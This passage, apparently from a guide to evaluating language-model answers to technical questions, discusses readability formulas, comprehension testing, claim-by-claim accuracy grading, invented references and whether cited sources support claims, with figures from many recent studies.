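score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means easier text. Plain English scores about 60 to 70, and anything below 30 is supposed to suit university graduates. Here are two constructed sentences of nine words each:

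| Sentence | Syllables | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solid electrolyte conducts lithium ions between the electrodes. | 20 | 206.835 − 9.135 − 188.0 | 9.7 |
| It lets them go from one to the other. | 10 | 206.835 − 9.135 − 94.0 | 103.7 |

The second sentence scores 94 points higher, entirely because its words are shorter, but a reader who sees it on its own can't tell what moves or where. The first sentence loses points for "electrolyte", "lithium" and "electrodes", which a technical answer needs. Scrambling it into "The solid electrodes conducts lithium electrolyte between the ions" would leave its score at 9.7, because the formula doesn't measure grammar, word order or meaning.

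Defining difficult terms helps the reader but doesn't reduce their syllable counts. A Florida law, *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023), requires a readability score of at least 45 but excludes medical terms and any words the policy defines. If an answer had already defined "electrolyte", "lithium", "ions" and "electrodes", the same rule would leave only five words to count in the first sentence, and that sentence's score would rise to 66.

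The same problem appears in real texts. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) tested several formulas, including Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, which converts the same two measures into a US school grade. A children's article about wind energy scored 16.5, the level of a college graduate, probably because of long words such as "electricity". A medical abstract full of unexplained abbreviations such as "GCDC" and "SPE" scored 10.

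Cachola and colleagues also compared the formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch–Kincaid correlated with the ratings at 0.16 and Flesch Reading Ease at 0.29. The best formula, Dale–Chall, which uses a list of familiar words, reached only 0.37, so the formulas don't capture most of what people notice. The best language model reached 0.56, which is also far from perfect agreement.

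The choice of readability formula can also reverse a study's ranking. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared biomedical texts simplified by people and by two models, Mistral and Qwen. The human texts were the easiest by almost three school grades on Dale–Chall, but the hardest on Flesch Reading Ease, where they scored 39.8 against 42.1 and 43.8 for the models.

Davis, Guevel and colleagues (2026) report readability scores in a typical way in *Evaluating large language models in patient education*. They put ten questions about hip surgery to ChatGPT-4 and Gemini, and listed a Flesch score and word count for each answer. The average scores were almost equal, at 37.7 for ChatGPT and 36.9 for Gemini, but the average lengths were 686 and 142 words. Flesch scores depend on average sentence length and syllables per word, so they don't reflect the time it takes to read nearly five times as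 much text. Davis and colleagues describe ChatGPT's answers as 79.2% longer, but Gemini's answers were 79.2% shorter, which makes ChatGPT's almost 400% longer.

Readability formulas still have a modest use. In *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, AHRQ warns that they don't measure comprehension but suggests checking for long sentences and unfamiliar words when a score is poor. A writer can then decide which long words are necessary.

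### Asking readers and testing them

Experts can rate clarity directly and notice problems that syllable counts don't measure, such as a missing step or an undefined abbreviation. But an expert may fill in the missing step without realizing it, so a newcomer's rating is better evidence of whether a newcomer can follow the answer. Graders should also rate clarity separately from succinctness, as in the superconductivity study, because a very short answer can be hard to understand.

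Ratings by the intended readers have a different weakness, since people can feel that they understand something when they don't. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* found that simplified health information made lay readers feel they understood it better, but concluded that objective tests of knowledge are needed. In a comprehension test, readers answer questions about the text after reading it.

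In the largest of these tests, Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or model-simplified texts in subjects such as biology, law and aerospace. Readers of the simplified versions answered 3.9 percentage points more of the multiple-choice questions correctly and rated the texts 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale, both modest improvements.

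Readers' ratings of a text don't always match how well they understand it. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which readers gave human and model summaries of medical research similar ratings but understood the human ones better. In the paper's own study, 50 people without medical training each read three summaries written by experts and three that GPT-5.2 had personalized for them. They understood the personalized summaries better and rated them higher. But they had asked a chatbot at least three questions before reading each personalized summary, and they always read the expert summaries first. The extra conversation or practice may explain some of the gain, so the study doesn't show that the model wrote more readable text.

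A comprehension test can also measure depth if its questions are demanding enough. Any version of the battery answer that explains the mechanism would let readers say how a thicker layer affects the voltage, but only the version with quantities would let them estimate the loss at 100 micrometres. Testing both would show whether the numbers helped these readers or only made the answer longer.

### When depth makes an answer harder to read

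Depth and readability conflict when a simpler word loses a distinction that matters. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) asked readers from various sciences to compare original summaries with versions simplified by a language model. They found the model's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. But the model sometimes replaced terms such as "NP-hard" with generic phrases. Replacing "NP-hard" with "very difficult" loses an exact claim about how a problem compares with a large class of others. Computer scientists would find the simpler version harder to use because they would have to guess which kind of difficulty it meant.

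Under a word limit, defining "millisiemens" may take space that an answer needs for the next obstacle, so an answer for car buyers should probably leave the unit out. It can still include the quantity by explaining that a layer ten times as thick wastes about 6% of the battery's voltage instead of 0.6%, which is easier to read and more relevant to a buyer.

When a technical term is necessary, AHRQ's *Tip 1. In a Quality Report, Write Text That's Easy To Understand* advises defining it immediately and explaining what it means for the reader. This makes an answer both deeper and more readable. The student analyses that beat Gauntlet by explaining the mechanism were also easier to follow, because they worked through the steps.

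Graders can tell which case applies by scoring depth and readability separately for the same named reader. The questionnaire in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* uses a similar method. People rate from 1 to 10 how easy a summary was to read and, separately, how adequate its level of detail was. Anyone who rates the detail below 10 then chooses between too much, too little and a mix of both. The last option is useful for technical answers because they can include a paragraph on a minor measurement but only one sentence on the mechanism.

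## Accuracy: counting and weighing errors

An answer is accurate if its claims are true, as far as current knowledge goes. A clear, detailed explanation can still be wrong. Graders can rate the accuracy of the whole answer or check each claim separately.

The specialists who reviewed GPT-4o's answers about thin films gave each answer a single accuracy rating from 1 to 5. This is quick, but a 4 doesn't show how many errors the answer had or whether any of them mattered. A grader may also overlook a wrong year or place in an answer that is on the right subject. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), which studies planted errors of this kind, adds a claim-by-claim check for that reason.

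### Checking one claim at a time

A grader might assess this made-up sentence: "Lithium metal can hold about ten times as much charge per gram as graphite, which makes solid-state batteries an exciting prospect, and a hard ceramic keeps the lithium from short-circuiting the cell." The grader splits it into three claims and discards the second, that solid-state batteries are an exciting prospect, because no evidence could settle it. The grader then checks the other two against the literature. The first is true and the last is false, so the sentence has an accuracy of 1/2. Finally, the grader judges how much harm the error could do. This error is serious because an engineer who believed the claim might build a battery that short-circuits.

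The score depends on how finely the grader splits the text. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) label whole sentences, and a sentence fails if any part lacks support. Under that rule, the example scores 0/1. If an answer made 20 claims in ten sentences, and two of those sentences contained one error each, it would score 90% by claim and 80% by sentence.

An answer can look more accurate than it is if graders discard claims they can't check. For example, nobody can yet check a prediction that cars with solid-state batteries will outsell all others by 2035, but it may be the most overconfident claim in the answer. Studies should therefore report how many claims the graders discarded.

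Checking claims by hand is also slow. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to check 944 claims, about 25 minutes each, so researchers often use a language model instead. In *EAVer* (2026), a model copies out an answer's claims, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups them by subject. It searches for evidence only when a group contains a claim rated medium or low. This reduces the number of searches, but a model that rated the old idea about hard ceramics as high confidence could approve it without looking it up.

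### Two answers that are 90% accurate

Suppose Answer A, the longer of the two constructed battery answers, makes 20 checkable claims, two of which are wrong, and Answer B makes ten, one of which is wrong. Both are 90% accurate, but a reader of A would acquire twice as many false beliefs as a reader of B, along with twice as many true ones.

The errors may also differ in importance. Suppose A swaps two digits in the charge capacity of lithium metal and two in that of graphite, while B says that a car with a solid-state battery will go ten times as far on a charge. A car buyer would never notice A's errors but might make a decision based on B's.

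| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 20 | 10 |
| Errors | 2 minor | 1 serious |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Penalty if all errors count as 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty if a serious error counts as 5 | 2 | 5 |

B has the larger penalty whenever a serious error counts more than twice as much as a minor one. As with weighted coverage, the ranking depends on the weight, so graders should agree on it before they see any answers. They also need to agree on who the reader is, since swapped digits could matter a great deal to an engineer.

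Some studies report the share of answers that contain any error, which penalizes long answers. If every claim had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims would have a 35% chance of being error-free (0.9¹⁰), and one with 20 claims would have only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰).

Real errors are not independent, however. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" noise and then discussed the wrong physics. The abbreviation means "Blade Vortex Interaction", a source of helicopter noise. A claim-by-claim count would record several errors, although they all follow from one misread abbreviation.

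### What a reference can't settle

A claim that is missing from the reference may still be true. For example, a grader who had only the eight-point battery list would need another source to check a claim about cost.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, show how often this happens. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, without looking anything up, and checked a sample of the claims. For GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, a random sample gave these results:

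- the evidence supported 68.4% of claims
- it contradicted 1.2%
- it could not settle 30.5%

GPT-5-mini is about 68% accurate if unsettled claims count as wrong and about 97% accurate if graders leave them out. In an article on a computational linguistics conference, the researchers found support in Wikipedia for four of ten claims but could not use it to settle the other six. They found support for five of those six on other selected websites.

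That example doesn't show that most unsettled claims are true. As the articles moved to more obscure subjects, the share of unsettled claims rose from 4% to 43%, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or below. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the rise mainly to gaps in the evidence. But models are also more likely to invent details about obscure subjects, and nobody can contradict an invention that no source discusses. The true accuracy could be anywhere between the two figures.

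A grading scheme needs a third label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. *IUQ* (2026) has a model judge mark each claim "correct" or "incorrect" against a Wikipedia article, which forces a verdict even when the article doesn't address the claim. Huang and colleagues found that automatic checkers that read short search results make a similar mistake, often calling a claim unsupported when they can't find the evidence. When they tested one such checker, SAFE, on claims from research reports, it recognised only 41% of the supported claims.

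A claim that matches the reference may still be false. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, give an example from biology. The claim that a protein called GBP is found only in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell, comes from a 1985 paper. Later researchers also found it in membranes and other parts of the cell. A grader with only the 1985 paper would mark the old claim correct and might mark the newer one wrong.

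### False, outdated, overconfident and misleading

An answer can give a reader the wrong idea in several ways, and some of them don't involve a false statement.

| Problem | Constructed example | Why it is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| False | Lithium metal can hold twice as much charge per gram as graphite | It can hold about ten times as much |
| Outdated | A hard ceramic stops lithium from getting through | Researchers once expected this, but microscopy has since shown lithium cracking a ceramic |
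| Overconfident | Solid-state batteries will certainly be cheaper than today's | Nobody knows yet, and one published estimate makes them more expensive |
| Misleading | Asked how much farther cars could go, an answer says only that lithium metal can hold about ten times as much charge per gram as graphite | The statement is true, but it suggests ten times the range |

An outdated claim is also false by today's standards, but it has a different cause. The model may have accurately repeated a good source that later work overturned, so a grader needs to know the date of the evidence as well as its content.

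Overconfidence depends on how sure the answer sounds. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, which researchers can compare with whether the claim is true. If a model gives 100 claims a confidence of 0.9 and only 70 are true, it is overconfident. Ordinary answers don't include these numbers, so a grader has to judge whether words like "will" and "may" fit the evidence.

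A model can avoid errors by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that errors are worse than abstentions and that most scoreboards reward guessing because they rank models only by correct answers. On one test of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini. If graders counted only errors, a model that never answered would get a perfect score, so they need to count both errors and correct claims.

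Misleading answers are the hardest to catch by checking one claim at a time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an expert who asked how diffractive optics are made and got an answer about their properties and uses. The expert said that "none of it's wrong", so the answer could have scored 100% for accuracy without addressing the question. The researchers dropped "misleading" from their list of error types because many different errors can mislead readers. That makes sense for diagnosing what went wrong, but to judge whether readers will be misled, a grader still has to read the whole answer and consider what they would conclude.

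### Gene articles against Wikipedia

In 2024, Skarlinski and colleagues, mainly at the research non-profit FutureHouse, compared statements written by a model with those written by people. FutureHouse built PaperQA2, a system that finds scientific papers and answers questions from them. The researchers combined several PaperQA2 queries to produce articles on 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles.

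The researchers sampled 500 statements from the Wikipedia articles and matched each with a statement from the PaperQA2 article on the same gene. They removed web formatting, put the references in a uniform style and shuffled the statements. Four expert researchers then graded them without knowing where each came from, and made 375 usable judgments.

| | PaperQA2 articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
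| Statements with no citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Statements with a citation that did not support them | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Share of cited statements that were supported | 86.1% | 71.2% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers then sorted the unsupported statements by cause. They attributed 12 of the PaperQA2 statements and 26 of the Wikipedia statements to faulty reasoning, such as contradicting a source or going beyond it. Another 10 PaperQA2 statements and 16 Wikipedia statements were probably right but had a wrong or overly broad citation, a difference that could be due to chance. So PaperQA2's lead doesn't seem to come mainly from better citations, although the team that built the system did the sorting.

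Skarlinski and colleagues call the PaperQA2 articles "significantly more accurate", but the graders were told to judge whether a statement was correct according to its cited source. Accuracy in the sense used here means that the statement is true in general. The graders' standard counted a true statement as an error if it had the wrong citation. It also counted false statements as correct if they were copied from a bad paper, so the 1985 claim about GBP would have passed if it cited the 1985 paper.

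The graders also disagreed on 9 of the 40 statements that more than one of them judged. That is a high rate, but it is unlikely to have favoured one side, because the graders didn't know who had written each statement. The human answers came from Wikipedia, whose volunteers write for general readers and weren't answering a question, so they were weaker than a specialist's reply would be. The test also didn't count omissions.

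### Eleven models on life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental impact, from raw materials to disposal. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), 17 practitioners reviewed answers by 11 models to 22 tasks in this field. The practitioners reported at least five years' experience and did not see the models' names. The models had no access to retrieval.

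In the 168 reviews, reviewers said whether an answer contained any inaccurate or misleading information and rated its accuracy and explanation from 1 (poor) to 4 ("expert / better than human"). The table shows the three models with the fewest flagged answers and the two with the most.

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation | Answers with inaccurate or misleading content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.75 | 25% |
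| Llama 4 Scout | 2.75 | 3.17 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 | 2.56 | 25% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.11 | 2.67 | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 62.5% |

No model averaged 3 ("good") for accuracy, and only Llama 4 Scout did for explanation. Gemma 3 had the lowest accuracy rating of all 11 models but a middling one for explanation, so a reader couldn't have relied on a good explanation as a sign of a correct answer. The number of flagged answers and the accuracy ratings also ranked models differently. Reviewers flagged equally few answers from Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash but rated Gemini's accuracy almost half a point higher.

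Most of these differences are uncertain because each model received so few reviews. DeepSeek-R1's scores are also unfairly low, because the survey showed its reasoning and its answer as one continuous text, which confused the reviewers.

Reviewers flagged 37.2% of all answers. Donaldson and colleagues write that "around one in five" contained factual errors, but don't explain the difference between the two figures. The lower figure may leave out answers that were only misleading, since reviewers had said in a trial that an accurate answer could still mislead through its explanation or formatting. On tasks that asked for references, some models invented up to 40% of them.

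The top rating implies a comparison with people, but no human answered the tasks. Few answers had more than one reviewer, so we can't tell from the study how often practitioners would have agreed. They might have disagreed often, because results in this field depend heavily on assumptions. Published estimates of bioenergy emissions range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on the analyst's system boundaries and assumptions about soil. One expert could therefore consider a model's figure correct while another considers it badly wrong.

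### What experts check and what they miss

Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied how scientists look for errors when nobody tells them what to look for. In February 2026 they published a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories:

- incorrect answers
- hallucinations (invented content)
- incomplete answers
- misread questions
- poor synthesis across papers
- formatting problems
- technical failures of the system

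They based the list on 68 answers to questions two experts had asked about their own papers. They then tested it with ten other scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session, the experts first commented freely on the answers and then reviewed them again using a checklist of 34 questions.

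During the free comments, all ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers and some kind of omission. They compared the answers with the papers and paid close attention to numbers, tables and mathematics, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. With the checklist, at least five found invented citation details, and the paper's table lists eight.

The checklist seems to have helped, though the experts found it tiring and might have caught some of these errors just by looking a second time. The answers came from Mixtral-8x7B, a small, old model chosen because it could run on local computers, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models make these errors. Its finding about the experts is more likely to still apply, since a newer model wouldn't change what they think to check.

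Huang and colleagues found that experts can also miss errors in the content itself. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors. After three more rounds, in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers, they judged 90.9% correctly. An expert's unaided verdict is therefore an unreliable standard for the accuracy of a long technical answer, even in the expert's own field.

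### Claim-level results for newer models

Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the test claims in Huang and colleagues' study lacked support. This is one of the few 2026 results on research questions, but it is not an error rate for whole reports, because the researchers chose important and risky claims and counted inconclusive ones as unsupported.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes claim-level figures for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which cover far more than science. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives three measures for models that could search the web.

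| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps to show whether a model made fewer errors just by saying less. GPT-5 Thinking made almost as many correct claims as o3, so saying less does not explain why its error rate was about a third of o3's. The figures also imply that GPT-5 Thinking made roughly one wrong claim per three answers but a major error in one answer in 21, so most of its errors were minor.

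Later figures are hard to compare with these. Aigazine, citing the GPT-5.2 system card, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers had a major error. But it gives 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had 4.5% and 4.8% in the 2025 chart. For the same model, the first rate fell by about three-quarters and the second rose by about half, so OpenAI had probably changed the test.

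In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Jay Peters reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, produced 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. That reduction could take the rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%, and readers need to know which to decide how far to trust an answer. In September, two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

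## Citation support: whether the sources exist and back the claims

Citations let readers look up a technical answer's sources instead of taking the answer on trust. But citations can fail in four ways, and a grader needs to check for each separately.

| Question | Constructed failure in an answer about solid-state batteries |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | For the claim that lithium can crack a ceramic, the answer cites a paper that nobody wrote |
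| Does it support the claim? | The answer cites a real paper on the same ceramic, but the paper only measured how well it conducts ions |
| Is it a good source for the claim? | For the future cost of a battery pack, the answer cites a manufacturer's press release |
| Does every claim that needs a source have one? | The answer gives a driving range in kilometres without a citation |

A program can often check whether a source exists by searching for its title. A person or a model has to read the source to judge whether it supports the claim. Judging whether better or later evidence exists takes knowledge of the field. Graders also have to agree on which statements need a source before they can check whether any citations are missing. A cost estimate needs one, for example, but the statement that lithium is a metal doesn't.

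### Citation recall, precision and F1

Asai and colleagues measure support and missing citations in ScholarQABench, the group of test sets that includes ScholarQA-CS. They use two scores:

citation recall = statements with a citation that supports them / statements that need one

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) with the formula used for coverage, 2PR / (P + R). In the researchers' version, a redundant citation can also lower precision. The example below leaves this out.

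Suppose an answer about solid-state batteries makes 12 statements that need support and has 15 citations. Nine statements each have one citation that supports them. The other three statements also have one citation each, but those sources don't support them. The remaining three citations are attached to statements that already have a supporting citation, but don't support those statements themselves. Recall is 9/12, or 0.75, precision is 9/15, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.67.

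Unlike coverage, citation recall is calculated only over the 12 statements the answer makes, so an answer that never mentions a challenge can still have perfect citation recall. Deleting the three unsupported statements and their citations would raise recall to 1, precision to 0.75 and F1 to 0.86. If those statements were true warnings about manufacturing, deleting them would make the answer worse despite the higher scores.

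A model may have found a source for a claim even if it doesn't cite one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots with web search based some claims on pages that their searches returned but they didn't cite. For ChatGPT, these claims had an average factuality score of 3.33, close to the 3.47 for claims supported by the pages it cited. Claims supported by neither cited nor uncited pages were less factual. Checking the uncited search results can therefore show whether a claim only needs a citation or may need to be deleted.

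### References that nobody wrote

Asai and colleagues tested how often models invent references. They had three 2024 models answer questions from memory and list the titles of the papers they relied on, then checked whether those papers existed. They compared the results with OpenScholar-8B, a version of their retrieval system built on a retrained Llama 3.1 8B.

| System | References per answer, computer science | Invented | References per answer, biomedicine | Invented |
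|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |

OpenScholar cites by number from passages it has just retrieved, so it has little opportunity to make up a paper, which largely explains its count of zero. That count doesn't measure whether the cited papers support the claims, and OpenScholar-8B's citation F1 was only 47.9 out of 100 on the computer science questions. GPT-4o without retrieval scored 0.1. These counts describe models from 2024, although *Nature* had accepted the paper by February 2026, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a notice from Ai2, which helped build OpenScholar.

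How often models invent references depends heavily on the task. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. GPT-4o, a newer model, did far worse on ScholarQABench. The specialist questions are a likely reason, since a separate study of economics found that references became less reliable as prompts became more specialized.

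In *HiSciBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to write literature reviews on 60 topics, ten in each of six sciences. A model judge scored the content from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured how many references they could verify, how many had correct details such as author and year, and how many the review represented faithfully.

| System | Content score | References per review | Verifiable | Correct details | Faithful |
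|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.99 | 35.0 | 19.3% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.65 | 21.4 | 19.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.44 | 11.4 | 17.9% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| S1-Literature | 4.82 | 81.0 | 22.4% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| SurveyX | 4.61 | 86.6 | 71.4% | 45.6% | 27.2% |

GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on content, although the researchers could verify fewer than a fifth of its references. SurveyX, a system for writing literature reviews, had by far the most verifiable references, but only 27.2% passed the faithfulness test.

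A reference can be unverifiable because its title is garbled, even if the source exists. Zhang and colleagues attribute 81% of the general models' unverifiable references to invention. That figure is close to the share of GPT-5's references that they couldn't verify (80.7%), so they may have counted every failed match as an invention.

The best recent evidence on models without search comes from biomedicine. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models to supply it. Fifty of the removed references were already fabricated in the published passages. The researchers searched four indexes for each title and counted a reference as verifiable if the paper existed and the model gave an identifier that led to it.

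The models invented 55.4% of the references overall, and the five models first released in 2026 invented 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost equal shares of verifiable references (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in only 28.7%. When the names were wrong, the models had usually got the first author right and made up the others. Wrong author names do little harm if the reader can still open the paper, but a wrong identifier is worse because it can lead to a different paper. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

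Rates of real references from different studies can't form a timeline because the tests differ. In biomedicine, about 5% of GPT-4o's references were real on ScholarQABench, but at least 47.1% were real in the test by Topaz and colleagues, where a published passage gave it clues to the missing references. Comparisons within one study are safer. In the Topaz test, GPT-5.5 produced verifiable references 75.8% of the time, a clear improvement on GPT-4o.

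### Models that search the web

Models that search the web mostly cite real pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten models and found that 5% to 18% were dead, depending on the model. It classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that measure, 3% to 13% of links were invented, though some of these pages may have existed without being archived. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate and also gave the most links, about 113 per question.

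Models can remove most dead links from their citations by testing them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models' shares also ended below 1%. But the tool doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim it is cited for.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, also tested whether sources support the claims. They gave 14 models 130 research questions on varied subjects, including science. They used a program to extract each claim with its citation and fetch the cited page, then used a model to judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

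| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's links support the claim they are cited for, but a reader may well miss this in a spot check because the pages work and are on the right subject. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of relevant pages stayed above 92% for both.

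Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page. The researchers' method of matching claims to citations might also contribute. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. A report with more uncited sentences would fail more often, even if the writer meant the citation to cover only the last sentence.

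Models may also add citations regardless of where a statement came from. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model with retrieval. They found that whether the model added a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

Support rates also depend on what researchers count. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues tested seven models in 2025 and found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The first figure is higher partly because a single unsupported statement means the whole response is not fully supported.

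### Perfect citations for a false answer

An answer can have a citation F1 of 1 and still be wrong, because an outdated source, such as the 1985 paper on the protein GBP, can fully support an outdated claim. An answer can also score 1 if it cites only an unrepresentative source, such as the one study that found a coating works when 19 others found that it fails. Experts who compared OpenScholar's answers with human ones noted that its citations were occasionally outdated or less relevant than more representative papers, and F1 doesn't measure either problem.

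Newer models often state firm conclusions when the evidence they cite is mixed. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". Their method extracts the main conclusions from a report. One model searches all the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model judge compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

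On 65 research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In one example, a report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones recommended against permanently freezing the important parts of the model, even though its own sources included evidence that freezing works.

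These rates may be too high. When a person rescored a sample of the conclusions, they agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. But the method can miss problems, because it looks for contrary evidence only in documents that the answer cites, so an answer that cites only the one favorable study out of 20 would pass.

This seems to happen partly because models don't read most of their sources. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on the short extracts shown in search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone had nearly as large an effect.

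### What automatic checkers miss

Automatic checkers have a similar weakness, because they often can't read the whole source. On ScholarQABench, when models without retrieval cited a real paper, Asai and colleagues compared the claim only with the paper's abstract. An abstract rarely includes every measurement, so this check can miss support that appears elsewhere in the paper. In the constructed example, if three of the nine supporting citations depended on details outside the abstract, the checker would find only six. For the same answer, recall would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, precision from 0.60 to 0.40 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.44.

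Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors can also make working links look dead. For the three newest models that Rao and colleagues tested, between 6.6% and 17.0% of links returned a code that usually means the site has blocked a program. Most of these links led to academic publishers. When the researchers tried such links in a real browser, 99.7% worked, so they were right not to count them as dead. Onweller and colleagues count blocked and paywalled pages as failed links. Under that rule, an answer could score lower for citing a journal article than for citing a free press release about the same result. Studies should report how many sources the checker couldn't open and how it counted them.

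Matching sentences to citations can also go wrong. Asai and colleagues found that a citation in one sentence often supports the sentence next to it, but their method marks that neighboring sentence as unsupported. They warn that their scores may therefore be too low. The method of Onweller and colleagues judges each citation separately, so it has trouble with claims that combine two sources. For example, if one source gives a battery's energy and another gives its weight, neither alone supports a statement about energy per kilogram, but the two together do.

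Even with the full text, model judges make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on a deliberately hard set of citations, only 18.4% of which supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores, which measure how well they identified the supported claims, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. A judge with an F1 of 0.75 might miss a quarter of the supported claims, and a quarter of the claims it approved might be unsupported. The differences between the judges were too small to show which was best. They were better at deciding whether a source was relevant, with F1 between 0.70 and 0.91, but relevance is an easier test, and most citations already pass it.

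### How citations affect a grader's choice

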